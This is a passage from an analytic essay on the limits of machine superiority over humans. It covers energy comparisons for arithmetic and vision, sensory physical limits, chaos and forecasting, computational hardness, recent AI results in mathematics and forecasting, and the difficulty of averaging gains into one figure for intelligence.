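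Nobody knows why deliberate thought is so slow. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time, although considering a hundred at once would win more games. The brain seems to have enough neurons to think faster. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that makes simple decisions much as monkeys do, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Thought may be slow because brains evolved to steer a body, which can go in only one direction at a time. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get round the limit.

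Multiplication is slow even by this standard. Two four-digit numbers contain about 26 bits, so a person who takes a minute to multiply them handles 0.4 bits per second, about a hundredth of the rate for naming objects. A calculator removes the 40 steps of long multiplication, but the person still has to press ten keys and read the answer. If that takes six seconds, the brain uses 120 joules, a tenth of what it uses in a minute. The person therefore gets a gain of only ten, although the chip's own gain over the brain is about 10^14. For a much larger gain, the numbers have to reach the chip without a person entering them, as they do in a spreadsheet or a weather forecast.

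### One glance

In 1996 Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot showed people unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked whether each contained an animal, which could be of any kind and in any position. After about 150 milliseconds, electrodes on the scalp picked up a difference in brain activity between pictures with and without an animal. People responded a few tenths of a second later and were right about 94 per cent of the time.

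In 150 milliseconds, the whole brain uses 3 joules and performs 10^13 to 10^14 synaptic operations. The extra energy for the task is probably closer to 0.15 joules.

Published figures for machines can be higher than this. Bahi's database gives 28 joules for classifying one image, a gain of only 0.1 over the brain. But the figure comes from a single set of measurements and seems to reflect very wasteful use of the hardware. An H100 could perform about 2 × 10^13 multiply-and-adds with 28 joules. ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, needs about 4 × 10^9 for one picture, or 5,000 times fewer.

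A data centre that processes pictures in large batches can do much better. If an H100 ran at peak efficiency, ResNet-50 would use about 0.013 joules per picture, including the energy used by the rest of the data centre. At a third of the chip's peak, it would use 0.04 joules, a 75-fold gain. Newer chips and 8-bit numbers could raise the gain to several hundredfold.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the brain. ResNet-50 picks one of 1,000 labels, while a person who glances at a kitchen also sees how far away the kettle is and whether it is about to fall. Unlike a person, though, a network can sort pictures for ten hours without a break.

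Machines also make fewer mistakes at labelling, though there isn't much room for improvement, since a score can't pass 100 per cent. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a system usually gets five guesses per picture. Cannell reports scores of about 75 per cent for untrained people, up to 95 per cent for trained people and around 99 per cent for the best networks of 2021. Many of the untrained people's errors came from not knowing the names of categories, which include gyromitra, a kind of mushroom.

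Cannell gives a reason to think that vision also leaves little room to gain speed by using fewer stages of processing. Each stage in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, because neurons have to collect a few spikes and send their own to the next area, so an answer after 150 milliseconds can have taken only about 15 stages in a row. ResNet-50, by comparison, has 50 layers. It is hard to see how any system could recognise thousands of kinds of object in far fewer stages than the brain, so a machine has to gain its speed by completing each stage faster. A modern GPU runs all 50 layers in roughly a millisecond, which is 150 times as fast as the brain.

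Cannell concludes that the fastest possible minds would have to be brain-like, and that a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain running on the same hardware. This is plausible for vision, and he extends it to thinking in general because the cortex uses similar circuits for everything it learns. But a person doing long multiplication for a minute goes through 6,000 successive stages of 10 milliseconds each, whereas the longest chain of gates in a chip's multiplier is only a few dozen gates long. The brain uses a nearly minimal number of steps for tasks that it learned to do in one pass, but far more than necessary for tasks that it has to work through by following rules, which include much of what people mean by thinking.

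### How close the senses come to physical limits

Light arrives in photons, and no eye or camera can detect less than one. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne found that people could see a flash when the eye absorbed only 5 to 14 photons. These photons were spread over about 500 rods (the cells we use in dim light), so a single rod must be able to respond to a single photon.

Jonathan Tinsley and colleagues (2016) tested whether a person can notice a single photon. Three people sat in complete darkness and said which of two moments had contained a photon. In the 2,420 trials where a detector confirmed that the source had sent exactly one, they were right 51.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they felt most confident, they were right 60 per cent of the time. The overall result could be luck, and the confident trials were few, so I wouldn't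 treat single-photon vision as settled. But even a perfect observer would have scored well below 100 per cent, because most photons that enter the eye never trigger a rod.

The eye's sharpness is also close to a physical limit. Light spreads out as it passes through an opening, and when the pupil is 2.5 millimetres wide, this spreading blurs details smaller than about 1/80 of a degree. People with good eyesight can make out details of about 1/60 of a degree.

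Researchers measure how well the brain interprets the light that reaches the eye by comparing people with an ideal observer, a calculation of the best result any system could get from the same image. Horace Barlow (1978) asked people to judge whether a pattern of random dots was denser in one place. They did about as well as an ideal observer that could use only half the dots, which is an efficiency of about 50 per cent. Bosco Tjan and colleagues (1995) found efficiencies of around 3 to 8 per cent when people recognised solid objects in noisy pictures, so an ideal observer could match them with a signal 12 to 33 times weaker.

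Computing cannot recover detail that left no trace in the light, so the limit these studies put on the gain applies however intelligent the machine is. Given the same noisy picture, even a superintelligence could use a signal only 2 to 33 times weaker than a person needs.

A machine can escape many of these limits by collecting more light. A telescope mirror 8 metres across gathers about 1.3 million times as much light as a fully open pupil and blurs fine detail far less. A camera can keep its shutter open for an hour, while the eye adds up light over only about a tenth of a second. Engineers can cool a sensor to reduce false signals, but an eye has to work at body temperature. Machines can also use infrared or X-rays, and combine the views of a thousand cameras.

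These gains all come from the sensor, though, and people share many of them by looking at the resulting image. A radiologist, for example, can easily see a broken bone in an X-ray.

*Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests judging human abilities on a scale from zero to the physical limit, rather than by comparison with other animals. On that scale, people would score fairly near the top for detecting faint light and extremely close to zero for multiplication.

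### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers of the time could play draughts and do well on intelligence tests, but nobody could give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has greatly improved animals' brain circuits for seeing and moving. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, and he thought it only seems hard because we aren't yet good at it.

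This explains why brains see well, but not why the computers saw so badly. Much of the reason is that vision takes so many operations. A computer that performed a million operations a second could multiply two numbers in a few microseconds, but it would have needed more than an hour to run ResNet-50 on one photograph, and far longer than a human lifetime to train the network. Once chips became fast enough and the internet supplied millions of labelled pictures, machines caught up with people at recognising objects within a few years.

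The human advantage lasted longer in other visual tasks. BabyVision, a test published in January 2026, consists of 388 visual puzzles that need little language or knowledge, such as following one line through a tangle. Adults scored 94 per cent. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored just under 50 per cent, below a typical six-year-old, yet models of the same generation could solve university-level mathematics problems. The test's developers think models lose details that are hard to put into words. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap.

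Robots were also improving quickly from a low level. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots using its π*0.6 model could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. A new training method more than doubled the number of tasks they completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks, and roughly halved their failures. In that year's BEHAVIOR challenge, teams programmed a simulated robot to do 50 household jobs. The winners scored 26 per cent, even with credit for partly finished work.

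Faster chips help less with touch and handling objects than they did with photographs. The internet has billions of pictures but few recordings of what a hand feels when it picks up a wet glass. Training on real objects is also slow, because a robot can't practise pouring faster than water falls. Developers can speed up practice with simulations, but the robot then has to cope with the simulation's errors when it handles real objects.

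### When a task fits the brain badly

These cases suggest that machines generally gain most on tasks the brain is poorly suited to, and the two calculations show what makes a task a poor fit.

| | Multiplying four-digit numbers | Recognising an object |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a person | 60 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Energy used by the brain | 1,200 joules | 3 joules |
| Synaptic operations | 4 × 10^15 to 4 × 10^16 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
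| Multiply-and-adds in a machine | 1 | 4 × 10^9 |
| Energy used by the machine | 10^-11 joules | 0.04 joules |
| Gain per joule | 10^14 | 75 |

The gain in arithmetic is about 1.6 × 10^12 times the gain in perception. A factor of 400 comes from the brain, which uses 400 times as much energy on the multiplication as on the glance. The remaining factor of 4 billion arises because multiplication is a far smaller job for a machine than recognising a picture. Most of the difference therefore has little to do with people being especially bad at arithmetic. The brain is poorly suited to tasks that need very few operations but that it can't do with few. It uses about 20 watts whatever it does, and it can't shut down everything except the few thousand neurons that might be enough for a small calculation.

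This also explains why gains of 10^14 are rare. They occur only on tasks that take a machine very few operations but take a person a long time. Writing a legal opinion or planning a factory's schedule takes a machine an enormous number of operations, so the gain per joule on such tasks can't come close to the gain in arithmetic.

The rule fails when the machine's method also fits the task badly. Suppose a language model with 100 billion weights does the same long multiplication in words and takes 300 tokens. It performs 6 × 10^13 operations to find a product that needs only one. If the model processes a hundred requests together, this multiplication uses about 15 joules, and the gain over the brain falls from 10^14 to 80. If it processes the request alone, the weights aren't shared across requests, so the multiplication uses about 750 joules and the gain is 1.6. A model that passes the numbers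 to an ordinary calculator program avoids most of this waste.

Memory is another exception. Evolution has suited the brain to recognising faces about as well as to any task, and a person can do it at a glance. But Rob Jenkins and colleagues (2018) estimated that people know about 5,000 faces on average, while a police computer can search a database of many millions. The machine gains a factor of thousands simply because it can store more faces.

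We also can't tell how well a skill fits the brain from its age. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, much younger than abstract thought, which Moravec puts at 100,000 years, yet reading is one of the fastest activities in Zheng and Meister's list. Children learn to recognise words with parts of the brain that already recognised objects, and after some years of practice they do it without effort. Nobody has found a similar way to teach the visual system to multiply four-digit numbers.

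## Tasks that limit any reasoner

Better hardware can improve performance only as far as the task allows. Noise in a photograph limits what any viewer can make out, and many tasks that don't depend on the senses have a ceiling too. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that a task can leave little room above human ability. It can be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

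### Perfect scores

Where people already get 95 per cent of cases right, as the invoice clerk does, a machine's gain in accuracy can't exceed a factor of about 1.05. But a machine that gets 99.95 per cent right makes only a hundredth as many mistakes.

The error rate is the better guide when one mistake can ruin a long job. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. Someone who gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and never goes back to check, will complete 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent, of such jobs. The machine will complete 95 per cent of them. The gain is 1.05 on each step but 160 on the whole job. (People do check their work, so the difference in practice would be smaller.)

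Physicians fell far short of a perfect score in a study that Microsoft AI described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Generalist physicians and Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent.

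On the hard cases, the system was right 2.3 times as often as the physicians, and a system that never made a mistake would be right only 2.8 times as often. The error rate has more room to improve. It was 17 per cent for the system and 64 per cent for the physicians, and the system's rate could mathematically fall another hundredfold. Part of the gap probably arose because the physicians were generalists, whereas a hospital would send such patients to specialists.

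Nobody knows how accurate diagnosis could become in an ordinary clinic. Doctors eventually solved the cases that the journal publishes, so evidence for the right answer existed. Many other patients recover or die before anyone finds out what was wrong with them, and some diseases look identical in their early stages.

### Perfect play

Perfect play leads to a draw in draughts, as it does in noughts and crosses. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved this in 2007, although draughts has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Chess has roughly 10^24 times as many, and nobody has solved it, but most experts expect perfect play to end in a draw too.

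Draws become more common as chess players improve. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), copies of the chess program Stockfish played each other at three limited strengths. They drew 1.1 per cent of their games at the weakest setting, 12.8 per cent at the middle one and 16.2 per cent at the strongest. Programs at full strength draw far more often. DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a 100-game match in 2017 with 28 wins and 72 draws, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026).

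The same paper finds that human players drew a larger share of their games after September 2020, when a much stronger version of Stockfish became available for free. In 36 of the next 38 months, the share of draws was higher than in any month before the pandemic. The pandemic disrupted tournaments during this period, but the share stayed high after players returned to in-person games, so better preparation with engines is a plausible cause.

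A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If a share D of the games ends in draws, the better player can therefore score at most 1 − D/2. AlphaZero's 64 points out of 100 were the most that 72 draws allow. The Elo system, which chess uses for its ratings, converts scores into a gap in playing strength:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A score of 64 per cent corresponds to an Elo gap of 100 points. If a perfect player won only 2 of every 100 games against some engine and drew the rest, it would score 51 per cent and be just 7 points ahead. Correspondence chess, where players can usually consult engines, already has this problem. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) reports that top players there draw so often that it is hard to measure differences between them with Elo ratings.

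Frequent draws between chess engines don't prove that either is near perfect, because two similar programs may overlook the same winning moves. The advantage of perfect play also depends on the opponent. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points lower, roughly the gap between the best people and the best engines, scores about one point in 100 games. So a perfect player might be only slightly better than today's engines and still beat any person almost every time.

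### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict it. Heninger (2023) calculates the limit for a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between disks is at least 5 centimetres.

A ball slightly off its intended line hits the curved edge of a disk at a slightly different point and leaves at a slightly different angle. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5. After N bounces, it has grown by a factor of at least 5^N.

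| Error in aiming the ball | Bounces until the error reaches 2 centimetres |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| A thousand times smaller | 7.6 |
| A million times smaller (the width of an atom) | 11.9 |

Aiming a million times more precisely makes the prediction last less than four times as long. Heninger concludes that nobody could predict more than 12 bounces, because quantum mechanics rules out aiming more precisely than an atom's width. That limit seems too strict for a steel ball of about 80 grams, because the uncertainty principle would allow an error of around 10^-17 metres if the ball and disks were otherwise perfect. Even that precision would extend the prediction only to about 22 bounces.

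If errors double at a fixed rate, the general rule is:

length of a useful forecast = doubling time × log2(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

Making measurements a thousand times more accurate extends a forecast by about ten times the period in which its errors double, because 2^10 is 1,024. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every day, the improvement would add about ten days, and ten more days would require another thousandfold improvement.

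The weather is probably less predictable than this rule suggests, because errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error in a storm's position ruins a forecast in five days, an error in features half as wide takes 2.5 days to spread to the size of the storm, and each further halving of the size halves the time. The forecast can then last 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... days, which never reaches ten, however small the features that the instruments can measure.

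The real atmosphere doesn't follow such neat numbers, but physics-based weather models show the same effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that very small starting errors in these models grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Meteorologists have long put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. Forecasts are now useful for about ten days, and *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites an estimate that cutting starting errors to a tenth would extend this to about 15 days outside the tropics.

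AI weather models have made that limit less certain. They learn from about 40 years of past weather and beat the best physics-based models on many measures, with far less computing. An earlier estimate was that forecasting from data alone would require 10^30 years of records. That estimate was based on searching the past for a day that closely matched today. A neural network instead learns general patterns and can apply those it learns in one region to another.

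Small errors also don't grow rapidly in these models, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute to the models' coarse training data. Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, has versions that forecast in steps of 24 hours or one hour. The 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version behaves more like a physics-based model, in that small errors grow faster, but its forecasts are useful for only two days. The 24-hour version apparently learns the average effect of small weather features without their errors spreading.

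Vonich and Hakim ran Google's GraphCast model on past weather, compared its forecasts with what had happened, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The error in the ten-day forecasts fell by 86 per cent, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. They suggest that small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather systems, which would make the atmosphere far more predictable than meteorologists thought.

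But a real forecaster can't adjust today's measurements to fit next month's weather. The adjustments also partly corrected faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the same adjusted starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four newer AI models also miss the rapid early growth of very small errors. A model that leaves out this growth can't show whether the atmosphere has it. The two-week limit is therefore open to doubt, but nobody has yet beaten it with a real forecast.

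Chaos limits prediction more than it limits action. Skilled pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps, which keeps it away from the disks. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that one can sometimes remove the chaos, for example by rapidly vibrating a double pendulum to hold it upright. It also objects that the argument from chaos would rule out successful human planning, yet people make plans that work in the same chaotic world. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, would ask a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events.

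These are good replies to the claim that chaos makes superintelligence harmless or useless, but they don't raise the limit on prediction itself. Heninger and Johnson think chaos may also make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make precise, long-term manipulation of a person harder. A salesman can still persuade a customer without predicting the customer's every thought.

### Forecasting human affairs

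There is also a limit to how accurately anyone can forecast elections, wars and prices, but nobody can calculate it. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening and no further information could improve that estimate. A forecaster who says 70 per cent will score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average. One who says 60 per cent will average 0.22, so perfect judgement reduces the score by less than 5 per cent.

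Often, though, a 70 per cent chance only reflects what the forecaster doesn't know, and better research would lower the score. Forecasters differ a great deal in how much of this uncertainty they can remove. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters, the people with the best records, predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

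AI now forecasts about as well as the best people. In the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place, the first time one had won. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot run by Metaculus had come 37th in the summer Cup a year earlier. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much more than 90 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every bot.

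The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reports a tie on another test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024 and that the institute has to extrapolate them to newer questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

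Even if AI matches the best human forecasters, that doesn't show that either is near the limit of possible accuracy. *The copier line* compares 527 ForecastBench forecasters with the market prices they saw before answering. None demonstrably beat those prices, and 442 did worse. Market prices may therefore be close to the best possible forecast, or the test may have too few questions to reveal a small advantage. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, predicts more progress because AI forecasters still have faults that look fixable, such as failing to read some web pages.

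A small advantage can matter a great deal if it applies many times. Someone who wins 55 per cent of even bets will be ahead after 101 bets about 84 per cent of the time, and after 1,001 bets 99.9 per cent of the time. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. About 1,100 successive gains of 1 per cent would produce the same 55,000-fold increase. The return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so luck probably helped. FutureSearch, the company whose AI came fifth in the Cup, had made 6 per cent since June.

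### Computational difficulty

Some problems have a definite answer that takes too long to find. Suppose you have a pile of items, each with a weight and a value, and want the most valuable selection that a bag with a weight limit can hold. Each item is either in or out, so n items allow 2^n selections, and every extra item doubles the number. A computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

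| Who checks the selections | Selections per second | Items it can handle in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.1 | 8 |
| A laptop | 10^9 | 41 |
| A laptop a thousand times faster | 10^12 | 51 |
| One of the largest AI data centres | 10^21 | 81 |
| Lloyd's imaginary one-kilogram computer | 5 × 10^50 | 180 |

The data centre is 10^22 times as fast as the person but can handle only ten times as many items. (The last two rows assume that checking a selection takes a single operation, which is generous.)

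Keith Adams argues in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that such problems limit any reasoner. The bag problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that nobody knows an efficient method that always finds an answer, although anyone can check an answer quickly. An efficient method for one NP-complete problem would give efficient methods for all of them. Nearly all experts believe that none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Adams suggests using hard problems to confine AI, much as cryptographers use them to keep out attackers.

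But the numbers in the table apply only to checking every selection, and there are faster methods. If the weights are whole numbers of grams and the limit is 10 kilograms, a program can consider the items one at a time. For each total weight from 1 to 10,000 grams, it records the highest value the items considered so far can reach. With 1,000 items this takes about 10 million steps, or a hundredth of a second on a laptop. The method fails only when the weights have so many digits that the program can't keep a record for every possible total.

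*10 quick takes about AGI* notes that results about NP-hard problems, those at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, concern methods that must work for every possible case. A particular case may have a pattern that makes it easy, and an approximate answer is often good enough. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is another hard problem. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports an exact solution for 85,900 cities and, by 2007, a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible.

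Cryptography is the best example for Adams's argument, because its designers choose problems without patterns that would help an attacker, and an approximately correct key is useless. But attackers can often avoid the hard problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways the US National Security Agency has done this, including stealing keys and reading data before encryption.

The writer Ramez Naam used computational difficulty to argue against runaway self-improvement in AI. Suppose the work of designing an AI grows with the square of its level, and a human team at level 1 can design a level-2 AI in a year. That AI works twice as fast as the team, so in the next year it can do twice the work and design an AI at level 2.83 (2.83² is twice 2²). The next is at level 3.36, and the levels never pass 4. But this assumes the hardware stays the same. If each generation has twice as much hardware as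 the last, the levels are 2, 4, 8 and so on, without limit. The levels are invented, and nobody knows whether the difficulty really grows with the square.

These limits apply to people too. A machine that can't solve the worst cases may still have much better shortcuts than a person, and that is enough to win a contest between them.

### What AI has proved in mathematics

In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a major theorem about computational difficulty that had been an open question since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Both are sums of products that take one number from each row and column. The determinant gives half of these products a minus sign, which makes a shortcut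 possible. For a table with 50 rows, calculating the determinant with this shortcut takes around 80,000 steps, whereas the best known exact method for the permanent takes more than 10^16.

The theorem shows that no method based on addition and multiplication can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. This limit applies to every AI, including future ones and those that proved the theorem. The theorem doesn't settle whether P ≠ NP. Approximation also helps here, because an efficient method can estimate the permanent very closely if none of the table's numbers are negative.

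Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that he produced it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. AI had solved hundreds of other long-standing problems since September.

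People were evidently far below the limit of what is possible in mathematics, or these problems wouldn't have stayed open for so long. But they may have been closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis than its 167 years as an open problem suggest. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's proof came out. They were still checking the draft at that point.

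The limit for mathematics as a whole is unknown. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Other statements may have proofs that are too long for any computer to write down. Nobody knows how many of the questions that mathematicians care about fall into either group. It is also unclear how much success in mathematics implies about other work. Understanding AI suggests that a model might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

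## Whether overall superiority can be measured

A computer can be trillions of times as efficient as a person at multiplication, slightly more accurate at recognising objects, and worse at planning a wedding. To turn such results into one figure for overall superiority, we have to choose which tasks to include, how to measure each one and how to average the gains. These choices can change the figure by many orders of magnitude.

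### Ranks, intervals and ratios

What we can do with a set of numbers depends on the kind of scale they come from.

| Scale | Examples | Comparisons that have a meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Finishing positions in a race | Order only |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius, chess ratings | Order and differences |
| Ratio | Length, energy, time | Order, differences and ratios |

Finishing positions in a race don't show whether the runner-up was a second or an hour behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences stay equal when we change units. For example, warming from 10 to 20 °C and warming from 20 to 30 °C are both increases of 18 °F. We can say "twice as much" only when a scale has a true zero, as length does but Celsius doesn't.

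IQ scores are based on ranks. Test makers give the questions to a large sample of people, put the results in order, and assign scores so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. Somebody who scores 130 did better than about 98 per cent of people, but didn't necessarily answer 30 per cent more questions correctly or think 30 per cent faster than average. The test makers could instead set the average at 500 and replace every 15 points above or below it with 100. The same person would then score 700, which is 1.4 times the average instead of 1.3.

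"Twice the IQ" means only a higher position in a ranking of people, and there are too few people to fill the highest positions. On the usual bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200 or more, but only about 8 billion people are alive. An IQ of 10,000 would correspond to one person in a number with more than 94,000 digits.

Elo chess ratings are more informative than IQ because the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. But the zero is still arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so a player rated 2,800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,400.

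The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a similar model for exams in 1960. In his model, the odds that a person answers a question correctly are the person's ability divided by the question's difficulty. *The Five ‘S’s to Rasch Measurement* explains that we can write the results as odds or as the logarithm of the odds without changing anything about the people or the questions. Ratios are meaningful on the odds scale, and differences are meaningful on the logarithmic scale.

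One precise meaning of "10,000 times smarter" could be that the machine's odds of solving any given problem are 10,000 times a person's. If a person succeeds half the time, the machine would succeed 99.99 per cent of the time. If a person has one chance in a million, the machine would have about one in a hundred. I think this is the most sensible reading of the number, but it works only if the factor is the same for every problem, and between people and machines the factor varies enormously.

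### Three ways to average

Suppose that a machine's gains on three tasks are 10^12, 10 and 1.1. The arithmetic mean, which is the sum divided by three, is about 3 × 10^11. The geometric mean, the cube root of the product, is about 22,000. The harmonic mean is 3 divided by the sum of the reciprocals:

3 ÷ (1/10^12 + 1/10 + 1/1.1) = 2.97

If the gains are in speed, the harmonic mean gives the gain on a job that combines the three tasks. If a person needs an hour for each task, the whole job takes 180 minutes. The machine finishes the first task almost instantly, the second in 6 minutes and the third in about 54.5 minutes, for a total of 60.5 minutes, so it is 2.97 times as fast. Even if it did the first two tasks instantly, it would be only 3.3 times as fast, because the third task, on which little improvement over a person is possible, would still take about 54.5 minutes.

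The arithmetic mean applies if the machine instead spends an hour on each task. In those three hours it does work that would take a person about a trillion hours, but nearly all of that work is on the first task. If that task is multiplication, few people will need that many multiplications.

The geometric mean doesn't correspond to any job, but it gives a consistent result whichever performance we divide by the other. If we divide the human's performance by the machine's, the three gains become 10^-12, 0.1 and 0.91. Their geometric mean is 1/22,000, which still makes the machine 22,000 times as good as the person. Their arithmetic mean is 0.34, which would make the machine only three times as good, whereas the arithmetic mean of the original gains was 3 × 10^11. SPEC, an organisation that publishes speed tests for computers, uses geometric means in its processor ratings.

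The geometric mean also happens to be close to Son's 10,000. But adding or removing a single task changes it a great deal.

| Gains included | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12, 10 and 1.1 | 3 × 10^11 | 22,000 | 3.0 |
| The same, plus another 10^12 | 5 × 10^11 | 1.8 million | 4.0 |
| The same three, plus another 1.1 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 1,900 | 2.1 |
| 10 and 1.1 only | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

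Counting multiplication and division as separate tasks gives a result about a thousand times higher than counting them as one and splitting object recognition in two. The choice of weights also changes the result. If multiplication gets 1 per cent of the weight and the other two tasks share the rest equally, the geometric mean is about 4. The mean rises to about 9,200 at 30 per cent and about 70 billion at 90 per cent.

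The result also depends on the unit of measurement. If the gain of 1.1 means 99 right answers in 100 instead of 90, then mistakes fall from 10 to 1. Counting mistakes therefore gives a gain of 10, and the harmonic mean rises from 3 to 15.

### A sum over every possible task

One way to avoid choosing tasks is to include all of them. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the "universal intelligence" of an agent, which can be any person or program that acts, as:

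intelligence = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V

An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards, such as a game or a maze. V is the reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 30-bit program about a billionth. An agent therefore scores well if it does well in many environments, especially simple ones.

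The definition covers learning, planning and prediction, and it doesn't favour tasks that people are good at. No agent can score above 1, because the weights add up to at most 1 and V is never more than 1. The limit on the weights follows from the rule that no program may be the beginning of another. If a human scored 0.2, nothing could be more than five times as intelligent as a human. A factor of 10,000 would be possible only if humans scored less than 0.0001.

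Nobody can find out whether artificial intelligence exceeds human thinking across all environments. The measure requires the shortest description of every environment, which no program can work out, and there are infinitely many environments to test. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes the measure as practically uncomputable.

Weighting environments by program length still involves a choice, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess is a very simple environment and counts for a lot. If translating from one language to another takes a 100-bit program, the weight of an environment can differ between them by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any fixed program of behaviour, even one that always does the same thing, there is a language in which it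 scores almost the maximum.

### Watts per unit of intelligence

Perrier replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks. Each task has a weight, and a system scores from 0 (failure) to 1 (success) on it. The system's intelligence is the weighted sum of its scores. Dividing its power in watts by that sum gives watts per unit of intelligence, so a lower figure is better.

Perrier then derives a minimum for this figure from the Landauer limit, kT ln 2 for each bit erased:

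1. A system that must erase at least N bits uses F × N × kT ln 2 of energy. F is the overhead factor, or how many times the minimum its hardware uses.
2. Its power is this energy divided by the time τ that it takes.
3. By assumption, its intelligence is at most α × N, where α is the most intelligence that one erased bit can yield.
4. Dividing power by intelligence cancels N, so watts per unit of intelligence can't be lower than F × kT ln 2 ÷ (α × τ).

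In the formula, better hardware lowers F and better methods raise α. If a brain uses about a million times the minimum power it needs, which is near the middle of the published estimates, perfect hardware running the brain's own methods would need a millionth of the power. Any further gain would have to come from better methods.

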